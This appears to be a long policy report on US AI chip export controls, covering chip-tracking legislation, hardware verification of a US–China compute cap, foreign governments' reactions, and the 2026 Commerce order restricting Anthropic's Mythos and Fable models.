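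Congress may soon require some form of location check on exported chips. House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a committee voted 42 to 0 in its favor in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*. In July, the office of Sen. Banks, who sponsored a related Senate bill, posted an article, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), that listed the act among three chip bills likely to join the annual defense bill.

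*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills. The Chip Security Act is probably among them, but it isn't law yet.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could implement it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026)). Nvidia already offers customers a tool that monitors chips across data centers and could indicate which country they are in.

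The Chip Security Act would be of limited help in verifying the training cap. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee-approved version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism has to show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but it doesn't have to show what the chip is doing. The requirement doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, so China would learn nothing from it about American compute.

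The department could also choose a weak mechanism from options that include location checks, on-site audits, and company statements. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the bill describes the audits as "periodic", which doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. A data center that knew when the auditors were coming could move the evidence. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted certificates from American-headquartered companies. Those might satisfy BIS, but Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on them.

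### The summons of Nvidia

The same device could check that both countries keep to a limit, or help one of them deny computing power to the other. A location check can show that a chip is in a declared data center, but it can also lead investigators to a smuggler. Requiring chips to get a new digital license every month could keep them out of an oversized training run, but whoever issued the licenses could also disable a rival's data centers during a war. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip whose license ran out would slow to 1 percent of its normal speed.

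On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the United States agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The alleged backdoors were hidden features that could let outsiders track the chip or shut it down. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' statements that the technology was ready. The regulator gave no technical evidence of a backdoor in its announcement. Nvidia denied that its chips had any and argued that building them in would help hackers.

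The regulator may have had other motives, since officials were also discouraging companies from buying the H20 that summer. But the concern was reasonable, because two months earlier members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act to keep chips out of China.

American supporters of the act have done little to make it sound neutral. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, argues that location checks would help keep American AI "dominant globally". This argument may persuade Congress, but it would be hard to explain to a Chinese negotiator considering the same technology for a joint agreement.

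### Designs that both countries could trust

Engineers have proposed several ways around this distrust. *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a small "guarantee processor" that would be sealed with an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could monitor and report what the chip did, and enforce agreed rules. The case is harder to trust than the software because there are better methods for proving that code is correct.

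One remedy is to publish the design so that anyone can examine it. Some open-source security components already exist. But publication may not be enough, because experts can miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that countries that distrust each other design the device together from the start, with each side's engineers justifying every choice to the other.

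Countries that couldn't work together so closely might each build their own part. Every message would pass through an American processor and a Chinese one, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. The two countries would still need a case that both trusted, perhaps an American one inside a Chinese one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent, which they think would be tolerable.

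They also consider having each country build the protective cases for the other's chips, which would give each a reason to make the cases hard to open. This arrangement would work badly for the guarantee processor itself, since a flaw in the licensing system might let the processor's maker restrict the other country's chips.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and test finished devices. If they examine a random share *p* of devices and *n* devices are bad, the chance of finding at least one bad device is:

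1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If inspectors randomly tested one in every thousand devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one bad device in a batch of 1,000 bad ones. They would almost certainly find one among 53,000, the number needed for a nine-month training run at the cap. But they would have only a 0.1 percent chance of finding a single bad device, which might be enough to steal a model. Random testing would therefore work much better for enforcing a training cap than for preventing theft.

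Ansari similarly concludes that a government laboratory can open a chip after delivery and alter its circuits, but that doing this to tens of thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. Ansari is more worried about a government secretly changing the design before production, which would affect every chip.

### The chips that nobody has counted

Nvidia's sales records would once have covered most of China's AI chips. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled and Chinese-made chips now provide about three-quarters of the AI compute inside China. Neither kind appears in American records of legal sales, and the United States can't require Huawei to install a security feature.

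Chinese factories could open their production records to inspectors, who could check them against the factories' equipment and supplies. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, so this would be manageable if China agreed. Smuggled chips are harder to count because they have passed through shell companies that had strong reasons to falsify their papers. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the chips smuggled through 2025 is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, enough for 12 simultaneous runs at the cap.

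Belfield argues that countries can't usefully stockpile AI chips because new ones soon make them obsolete. This is true for a company trying to stay at the frontier, but obsolescence does little to prevent someone from using stockpiled chips to exceed a fixed compute cap. Chips that could do 5 × 10^26 FLOP in nine months today could do the same in 2030 if they still worked, and better algorithms would probably let their owner train a stronger model with the same amount of compute.

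Some of this uncertainty would exist even without denial. China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and any government could hide chips it had bought legally. But denial gave Chinese companies a reason to buy chips in secret, so an agreement would now begin with a large stock of chips that their owners want to hide from inspectors.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's plan would make imports of the best chips depend on international certification. He borrows this idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to countries that don't meet international safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would also promise not to use their own chips for excessively risky training runs.

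He sets out four phases:

1. Governments give each leading chip a unique ID and log its transfers. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for a chip until passing it on, and auditors make random checks.
3. New chips get security features such as location checks and remote licensing.
4. Members withhold the best chips from countries that stay outside the system.

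The proposal is attractive to China, which could get chips by accepting rules that also bound the United States. The United States might also have to change, by passing a federal testing law, to qualify for chips under such an agreement.

The order of the phases is a weakness, because the first three would tighten existing controls and the offer to China would come last. Chinese leaders would see years of better tracking before they saw any benefit, and they might reasonably doubt it would ever come. An early trial could help, such as a license for a fixed number of chips in return for inspection of one Chinese data center.

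Belfield acknowledges that his plan could encourage smuggling, divide countries into those with chips and those without, and increase tension with China. He replies to the last objection that the existing controls gave China no path to better access. That was a fair answer in September 2024, when he wrote the paper. Since then, the United States has given away part of what it could have traded through the H200 decision. His plan also assumed that China was years or decades from supplying itself with advanced chips.

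### Preparing for verification before an agreement

IFP wants governments to develop verification tools before they need them. It reports that, even by optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. It warns that without better tools, governments that wanted to slow only the most dangerous work might have to shut down whole data centers.

IFP proposes a consortium of AI companies, government and charities, co-led by CAISI. The consortium would provide hardware for experiments and build a pilot data center where outsiders could verify the work. It would also run a contest in which teams with their own small clusters sign mock agreements, such as a ban on training new models. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. The contest would address one of the largest gaps in the evidence, which is that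 few people have so far tried hard to defeat these tools.

The new US–China dialogue on AI could be another place to prepare. IFP suggests that American and Chinese officials discuss which verification tools they would use, and whether to check each other or rely on a third party. These discussions wouldn't commit either country to a limit, but they would be more technical than RAND advises for now, and perhaps more technical than the White House would allow.

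IFP's other recommendations show how hard it would be to keep verification separate from denial. In the same report, IFP supports the Chip Security Act, tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and more American spying on Chinese labs and chip companies. It also recommends that BIS keep a registry of AI chips, partly to support verification. An American official who wants both a larger lead and the option of a deal could consistently support all of these proposals, but a Chinese official could easily conclude that the registry was mainly for finding China's chips.

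IFP admits that American government involvement might reduce other countries' trust in the tools, but considers speed more important than international support at this stage. That is reasonable for early prototypes but risky once engineers settle on a design, since a meter that only Americans trust can't verify a mutual limit. The contest offers a fairly easy way to reduce this risk. IFP would already let national AI institutes enter, so the organizers could publish the designs and invite a Chinese team to try to break them.

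## How other countries see US control of AI chips

Most governments outside China have gone along with US chip controls, including some that objected in public. They need American chips and investment, so their compliance is weak evidence that they think the controls are fair. The US also needs their cooperation. For example, Chinese companies rent chips in Southeast Asia, and smugglers send servers through the region. Inspectors checking a limit on AI training would probably also have to visit data centers there.

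### Where the world's AI compute is

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. Many of the chips that provide this computing power are in other countries. In 2025, Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of Oxford University found data centers specialized for AI in only 32 countries and none in the other 160 or so. They studied the large cloud companies, so they may have missed private and government clusters, and some countries have built data centers since.

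Sales records are a poor guide to where AI chips end up. In 2025 Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its chip revenue to Singapore, but customers there used only 1 percent of the chips (Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Most of the rest went directly to buyers elsewhere.

A country with no AI data center can still rent compute from abroad, but US export policy partly determines whether it can ever build its own.

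### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule that BIS issued in January 2025 divided the world into three groups:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Middle | Almost everyone else, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil, the Gulf states and 17 of the 27 EU members | Capped at 790 million TPP per country through 2027 |
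| Bottom | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Presumption of denial |

The middle-tier cap equals about 50,000 H100s. A country that put all of them into one cluster could have repeated the Grok 4 training run in about nine and a half months.

Countries could get more chips in several ways. Orders below about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer didn't count toward the cap. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security. A company that met American security standards could apply for up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027. The largest cloud companies from the top tier could build abroad under a general authorization if they kept at least 75 percent of their compute in top-tier countries and put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies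 also had to keep half of their compute in the United States.

How well a country regulated AI had no bearing on its tier. The EU AI Act gives developers the same safety duties in Germany and Poland, yet Germany was in the top tier and Poland in the middle one. Military alliances don't fully explain the tiers either, since Poland and Portugal both belong to NATO but were in the middle tier. BIS was probably more concerned about how well each country could prevent theft and smuggling.

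### Reactions before the rule was dropped

The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule. Two senior commissioners said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all member states should be able to buy chips without limits. The rule's tiers also conflicted with the EU's single market, in which goods normally move freely between member states. Poland complained publicly, and Swiss officials contacted Washington to seek better access.

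In India, an electronics industry association expected the US controls to have little effect at first but worried about the much larger data centers that companies were planning for later years. The government's own AI program was then arranging access to fewer than 20,000 chips, well below the cap.

The Gulf states mostly negotiated for access to chips. Days after the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a huge data center campus in Abu Dhabi. Under a preliminary deal that Reuters reported, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, at least ten times what the rule's cap would have allowed the whole country over three years. That November, the Commerce Department approved smaller amounts, allowing the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up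 to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s.

Foreign protests may have helped end the rule, but Nvidia and other American companies had also fought it, and the new administration preferred to bargain with countries one at a time. Bargaining suited the Gulf states, which had money and energy to offer. A poorer country might have done better under a published cap, because it would at least have known how much it could buy.

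### The five countries added in 2026

The November 2026 rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Morrison Foerster describes an exemption for chips going to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transaction.

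Suppose Google and a Malaysian company each want 2,000 H100s for neighboring data centers in Johor. Google's supplier has to file a report, while the Malaysian company's supplier has to get a license and might be refused. The security argument for this is reasonable, because American authorities can punish Google more easily if the chips disappear. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors.

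Singapore responded carefully. Two ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and US authorities (Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026)). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but would help American officials carry out checks and act against businesses that used Singapore to get around the controls. The two governments had already agreed to work on "continued trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). But Wong called US claims about excess capacity in Singapore "misguided and wrong", the Straits Times reports.

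Malaysia has more at stake because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. Within two days, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on providing data center services to third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026)). The government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once it had an official answer (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)).

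On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept a condition requiring American companies to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. But it would not stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing and making chips for their own markets. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its chip industry. The condition he described isn't part of the November rule as Morrison Foerster explains it, so he may have been talking about separate trade negotiations.

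Indonesia said it had prepared three measures in response to the US rule on AI chip exports (Antara News, *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls*, 2026). Days later, the United States said it was ready to set up secure cooperation on AI exports (Antara News, *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia*, 2026). Indonesian officials had been unhappy before the rule. In July, a deputy minister said that Indonesia was "nowhere" in the AI supply chain and that other countries were weaponizing technology chokepoints (Juwita, *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*, 2026).

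Brazil's government began assessing the rule's effects, which could include delays to a federal supercomputer. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, explains that the rule lets Washington approve or refuse sales by its own security criteria, and so isn't an embargo. The Brazilian Report, in *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), complains that the rule gives no reason for listing Brazil. It suspects the reason is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok has planned a large data center. Thailand's inclusion is easier to understand, since the White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 there.

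### What would make denial legitimate

A country that isn't the target of chip controls has four good reasons to ask before accepting them. Does it share the danger? Do the same rules bind everyone? Did it have a say? Does it get anything in return? The two rationales do well on different questions:

| What the country would want | Safety rationale | National-security rationale | US rules so far |
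|---|---|---|---|
| A shared danger | Yes | Only if it also fears China | Partly |
| Equal rules | Yes, in principle | No | No |
| A voice in making them | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Private talks, and comments after the rule takes effect |
| Benefits in return | Not guaranteed | Possible, as a reward for alignment | Mainly for countries with something to offer |

An engineered pathogen or an AI system that escaped control could hurt people in Jakarta as much as people in California. The danger of a stronger Chinese military is real for Japan and Taiwan, but it is a much less persuasive reason for controlling chips in Malaysia, which wants both Chinese and American investment.

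There is also a safety argument for restricting chip exports to countries other than China. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes the concern that a race among three or more countries would leave less room for testing than a race between two. The formal models by Armstrong and colleagues support this when the teams know each other's capability. This concern is a reason to limit large training clusters in the Gulf, but a much weaker reason to require a license for an Indonesian company that only wants to run finished models.

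The existing rules do worst on equal treatment. A safety rule could apply the same training threshold in Texas, Johor and Shanghai, but a national-security rule couldn't. American officials could still treat third countries more equally by basing exemptions on a data center's security practices instead of on where a company has its headquarters. Malaysian data centers with good security would then qualify, and American ones would lose their exemption if their security was poor.

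Neither the safety rationale nor the national-security rationale guarantees other countries a voice. A small group of rich democracies could write strict safety rules for everyone else, and Belfield's plan for a joint project of the United States and its allies has some of this problem. BIS issued the November rule without prior notice, though Morrison Foerster says the public can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect. For foreign governments, private talks probably matter more than public comments, and those talks favor countries that the United States needs.

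Unequal rules can still be legitimate if countries agree to them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, but those countries promised to pursue disarmament, and the treaty offers the others help with nuclear power. Nearly every country joined, though many have since complained that the nuclear powers haven't kept their promise. They can raise these complaints at the treaty's regular review conferences. Countries affected by US chip controls have received no comparable promise and have no similar forum for complaints.

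Little polling covers chip controls themselves. The closest evidence is a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, in which a median of 37 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53 percent for the EU and 27 percent for China, the main US competitor.

### What China offers

China presents itself as the country that wants to share AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which more than 140 countries sponsored and the United States supported. The resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, a phrase China can cite against export controls. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, and said that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

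On paper, this offer does well on voice and benefits, but it's weaker in practice because a resolution doesn't supply any chips. China is short of advanced chips itself, and Winter-Levy thought it was unlikely to export many while the shortage lasted. China also uses export controls of its own, including on rare earths, so its objection to discrimination depends partly on who is discriminating.

Open-weight models are the most useful thing China offers countries without compute. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of 18 H100s, and running the model would take a few more chips for working memory. A university or ministry could afford that, and no foreign government could switch the model off. But open-weight models are also the part of China's offer that worries safety researchers most, because users can remove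 the safeguards.

### Sharing chips with countries that accept safety rules

Several researchers have proposed offering chips in exchange for safety commitments. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) is named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program. Member countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely, and use export controls to keep non-members from undermining the regulation and benefit-sharing. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would similarly make access to chips depend on certified regulation. Both proposals would do better than current US policy on all four questions, provided that the United States accepted the rules too.

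Winter-Levy calls using exports as a bargaining tool a "strategy of leverage" and notes that its supporters include people who want international safety standards. The United States has already used a version of it. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. This shows that a buyer will accept intrusive terms to get American technology. American officials could have asked for safety tests as well.

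Most countries without compute have no frontier developers to regulate, so a promise to regulate them is easy to make and achieves little. Malaysia and Indonesia could offer something more valuable by reporting who uses large clusters on their territory. Indonesia, for example, could report every customer with more than 10,000 H100s, whether American, Chinese or local, in return for a guaranteed supply of chips for its own universities and companies. These reports would help enforce the current controls and could later help verify a mutual limit. The Indonesian government could also defend this arrangement at home more easily than one that required it to give the US a list of only its Chinese customers.

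### The case for sovereign AI

Countries that can't rely on American supply have reason to build their own. That reason became stronger in June 2026, when the US order restricting Anthropic's newest models led the company to withdraw them worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. They conclude that a producing country can withdraw access within days, even from allies.

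Winter-Levy cites the argument that US restrictions on commercial satellites helped rival foreign space industries grow. If the same happened with AI, chip controls could eventually lead to more independent developers and the crowded race that supporters of the safety rationale fear.

For now, few countries could afford to join that race and keep training frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the most advanced AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. If a country matched the leaders' spending today and then kept its budget flat, in three years it would be spending between an eighth and a forty-third as much as they were.

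Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller countries control how they run models, even if others train them. They would combine this with guaranteed access to American models, open-weight alternatives, shared regional facilities and better ordinary cybersecurity. This seems sensible, but it doesn't remove the dependence on chips. A company in São Paulo now needs a US government license to buy H100s, even if it wants to use them to run Kimi K3.

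"Sovereign AI" need not be much of a safety problem. A country that runs existing models on a few thousand chips adds little to a race between frontier labs, though it may create more places from which someone could misuse those models.

### Whether doubts about legitimacy have changed conduct

So far these doubts have changed governments' statements more than their actions. Public statements can overstate or understate a government's opposition. A leader may sound defiant at home while cooperating with Washington, and an ally may prefer to object in private. The title of the South Korean essay in *The Post-October 7 World*, a CSIS collection on the 2022 controls, calls for "increased (but quiet)" coordination with the United States.

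Diversion has continued, but smugglers do it for money, and there is no sign that they would stop if they thought the rules were fairer. Governments have generally acted against diversion when pressed. Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and other companies in February 2025, and Singapore let BIS inspect Megaspeed's equipment that June. Malaysia has asked data centers to stop doing business with the blacklisted companies, and its customs service is helping review suspicious shipments (Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

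Purchases of Chinese chips have been limited. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei chips, then withdrew the remarks within about a day, which suggests that American disapproval still had considerable influence. Winter-Levy reports that Saudi Arabia went further after facing limits on American chips, expanding joint ventures with Chinese companies and investing $400 million in Zhipu, now Z.ai. But the kingdom's AI company, Humain, still wanted Nvidia's chips, so the Chinese investments may have been partly a way to bargain for them.

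None of the five governments has refused outright to cooperate with the November rule. Anwar's promise to protect Chinese investment would become a refusal only if Washington demanded that he end it. Singapore says it doesn't enforce foreign export controls, but it has helped American inspectors.

The harm to the United States may instead be that other governments put little effort into enforcing its controls. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship American AI chips. In December 2026 Johari told parliament that officials couldn't enforce the new US rules because they didn't know who was importing the chips, and that Malaysia had asked Washington for a list (AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026)). A government that believed the chips endangered its own people would have had a stronger reason to start a register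 itself, though Johari may only have been describing a shortage of records.

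## Which agencies hold the power to control compute

In the United States, the legal power to restrict AI chips belongs mainly to BIS, an export-control office in the Commerce Department. CAISI, which tests frontier models, is in the same department but can't order a company to do anything. In 2026 the Treasury, White House staff and company executives influenced decisions that formally belonged to Commerce. None of them was responsible for preventing accidents in American AI labs.

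### What the Export Control Reform Act allows

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President control exports of dual-use goods, software and technology, mainly through the Secretary of Commerce. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), officials may use these controls only as far as necessary to protect national security or significantly further foreign policy. They must first consider the effect on the economy. The permitted purposes include:

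- keeping goods out of weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, threatening military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure;
- preserving America's "qualitative military superiority";
- protecting human rights and promoting democracy;
- carrying out international agreements.

These purposes cover many kinds of deliberate misuse, such as using AI to attack a power grid. They don't mention accidents, so officials would probably have to treat those as a foreign policy concern. If the United States joined a treaty limiting compute, BIS could enforce the treaty's export rules under the present law's clause on international agreements.

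Congress could make AI safety an explicit reason for export controls, as it has changed their purpose before. After the Second World War, Fergusson and colleagues explain, it kept some wartime controls mainly because foreign demand was pushing up American prices. In 1949, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, it made foreign policy and national security explicit reasons for the controls.

The act also applies to some activity inside the United States. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in an American office counts as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident or has certain other protections. BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. Anyone who willfully violates the act can go to prison for up to 20 years.

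### How departments share license decisions

The act endorses the procedure in a 1995 executive order, which works roughly as follows:

1. Commerce sends a license application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal.
2. If they disagree, a committee discusses the case and its chair, a Commerce official, decides.
3. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority vote. Further appeals go to a cabinet-level board and then to the President.

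A department that opposes a sale can therefore delay it and make senior officials take responsibility for the decision, but it can't veto it. CAISI has no vote at any stage.

The public has little part in export-control decisions. Federal law exempts most of them from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to invite comments on new rules and lets people challenge those rules in court. Courts can still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their legal authority, but these are harder to win. Federal law also keeps most license applications confidential. Secrecy makes sense when an application involves a suspected spy, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether BIS treats similar buyers alike.

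### CAISI's job and resources

The Biden administration created CAISI as the AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and gave it a narrower job, which includes testing models for national-security dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, evaluating foreign models, and working with American developers. It tests American models under voluntary agreements and can't require a company to submit a model or delay a release. It also has no power to deny anyone chips.

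In 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute. BIS has far more money, and has asked Congress to raise its budget for enforcement alone from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global (2026). But BIS is short of staff for some of its work. As recently as 2024, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

Moving some of this money to CAISI would buy more tests, but it wouldn't give CAISI the power to act on the results.

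### The order against Mythos and Fable

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but with safeguards against misuse for hacking. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way around some of the safeguards. Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the workaround to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted the government, according to The Decoder.

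On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused. Shortly after 5 p.m., Lutnick sent a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The company couldn't quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so by 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

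Commerce exempted a group of trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls a few days later. By then Anthropic had added filters that it said blocked the reported techniques 99.9 percent of the time, though they would also block harmless coding requests more often (CyberScoop).

The government acted about a day after Jassy's warning. That speed could have prevented serious harm if the danger had been severe, and no federal AI safety law would have let officials act. But it is doubtful that the danger justified the response. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions software defenders normally ask (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws.

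It's unclear how much the government's own experts contributed to the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the model's risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was CAISI's job. But according to Anthropic, CAISI found both the original and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong (ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*). If so, either CAISI was less worried than the officials who issued the order, or those officials acted before getting its opinion.

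Officials may have had other reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency export controls before Fable's release. Anthropic had offered Mythos to about 50 organizations that weren't on a government-approved list, including a South Korean company that officials suspected of ties to China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the order to China. But the letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so the company had to guess what it needed to fix.

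### The legal basis for the order

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department's letter cited two legal grounds, and both have problems.

The first ground was the 2018 act's section on emerging technologies, which covers technologies the government has identified through a process that includes several departments and public comment. Fable had been public for three days, so it is unlikely to have gone through that process. Kessler told Congress that the letter had no interagency review and didn't need one. The other ground was a regulation meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce used it to restrict foreign people everywhere.

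The order also departed from BIS's long-standing view that remote use is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

If officials were worried about hacking by anyone, export law also led them to restrict the wrong people. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital's security team lost access. The order also wouldn't have stopped Anthropic's American staff from using Mythos to help build a more powerful model.

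Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls are poorly suited to AI services because the model stays on American servers while people abroad use it. Companies then have to judge who their users are and what they intend, even though their commercial interests may conflict with the government's aims.

The order made voluntary testing harder for developers to refuse. Trump's executive order on testing, signed ten days earlier, had ruled out a mandatory license. In July, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't take part. Mayer Brown notes that, at the government's request, another developer had already limited a new release to partners it disclosed to the government. Developers therefore have good reason to comply with requests that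 aren't legally binding, and they can't look up the standard their models have to meet.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia partner. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. US authorities suspect that former executive of spying for China, but China calls the allegation groundless and Megaspeed says its business is lawful (*US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, The Straits Times, 2026).

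The Commerce Department had reportedly paused its investigation of Megaspeed, but accounts differ on why. Rhodium Group cites reports that the pause came after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. It adds that Commerce delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months, although Bessent and others were pressing it to act. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to a request from the Justice Department, which was conducting a criminal investigation.

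Both accounts could be true, since prosecutors often ask other agencies to stand back while they build a case. But such a request wouldn't fully explain the delay in adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, which restricts future sales and doesn't require a conviction. Secrecy wasn't a strong reason to wait either, because Megaspeed already knew about the investigation.

Bessent complained publicly that Commerce had not blacklisted Megaspeed. On November 23, Commerce blacklisted it and six linked companies from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Officials will probably refuse licenses to supply them. The American and Singaporean investigations continue (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*).

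A committee from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides by majority vote which companies to add to the list. Outsiders can see which companies it adds, but usually not which it considered or who wanted to wait. In this case, the pressure for an explanation came from news reports and a rival cabinet secretary. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts asked why the listing had taken so long, and Democrats began investigating Nvidia's influence.

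The delay was part of a wider halt, as BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025. The Straits Times reports that the administration held off listing more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Someone who wants an agreement with China might welcome that restraint, but officials had no public standard for deciding when better relations were worth the risk, and they didn't have to explain their choice.

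### Who wrote the November 2026 rule

BIS issued the rule on rented compute a week after the Nvidia scandal broke. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. BIS's press release also credited them. BIS specialists probably helped, since the rule relies on TPP and on existing chip definitions, but the public can't tell how much.

White House staff had also done much of the work on the October 2022 rule. The Treasury's leading role is more unusual, though the department has some relevant experience from enforcing financial sanctions, which require banks to identify their customers. The November rule requires something similar of data centers.

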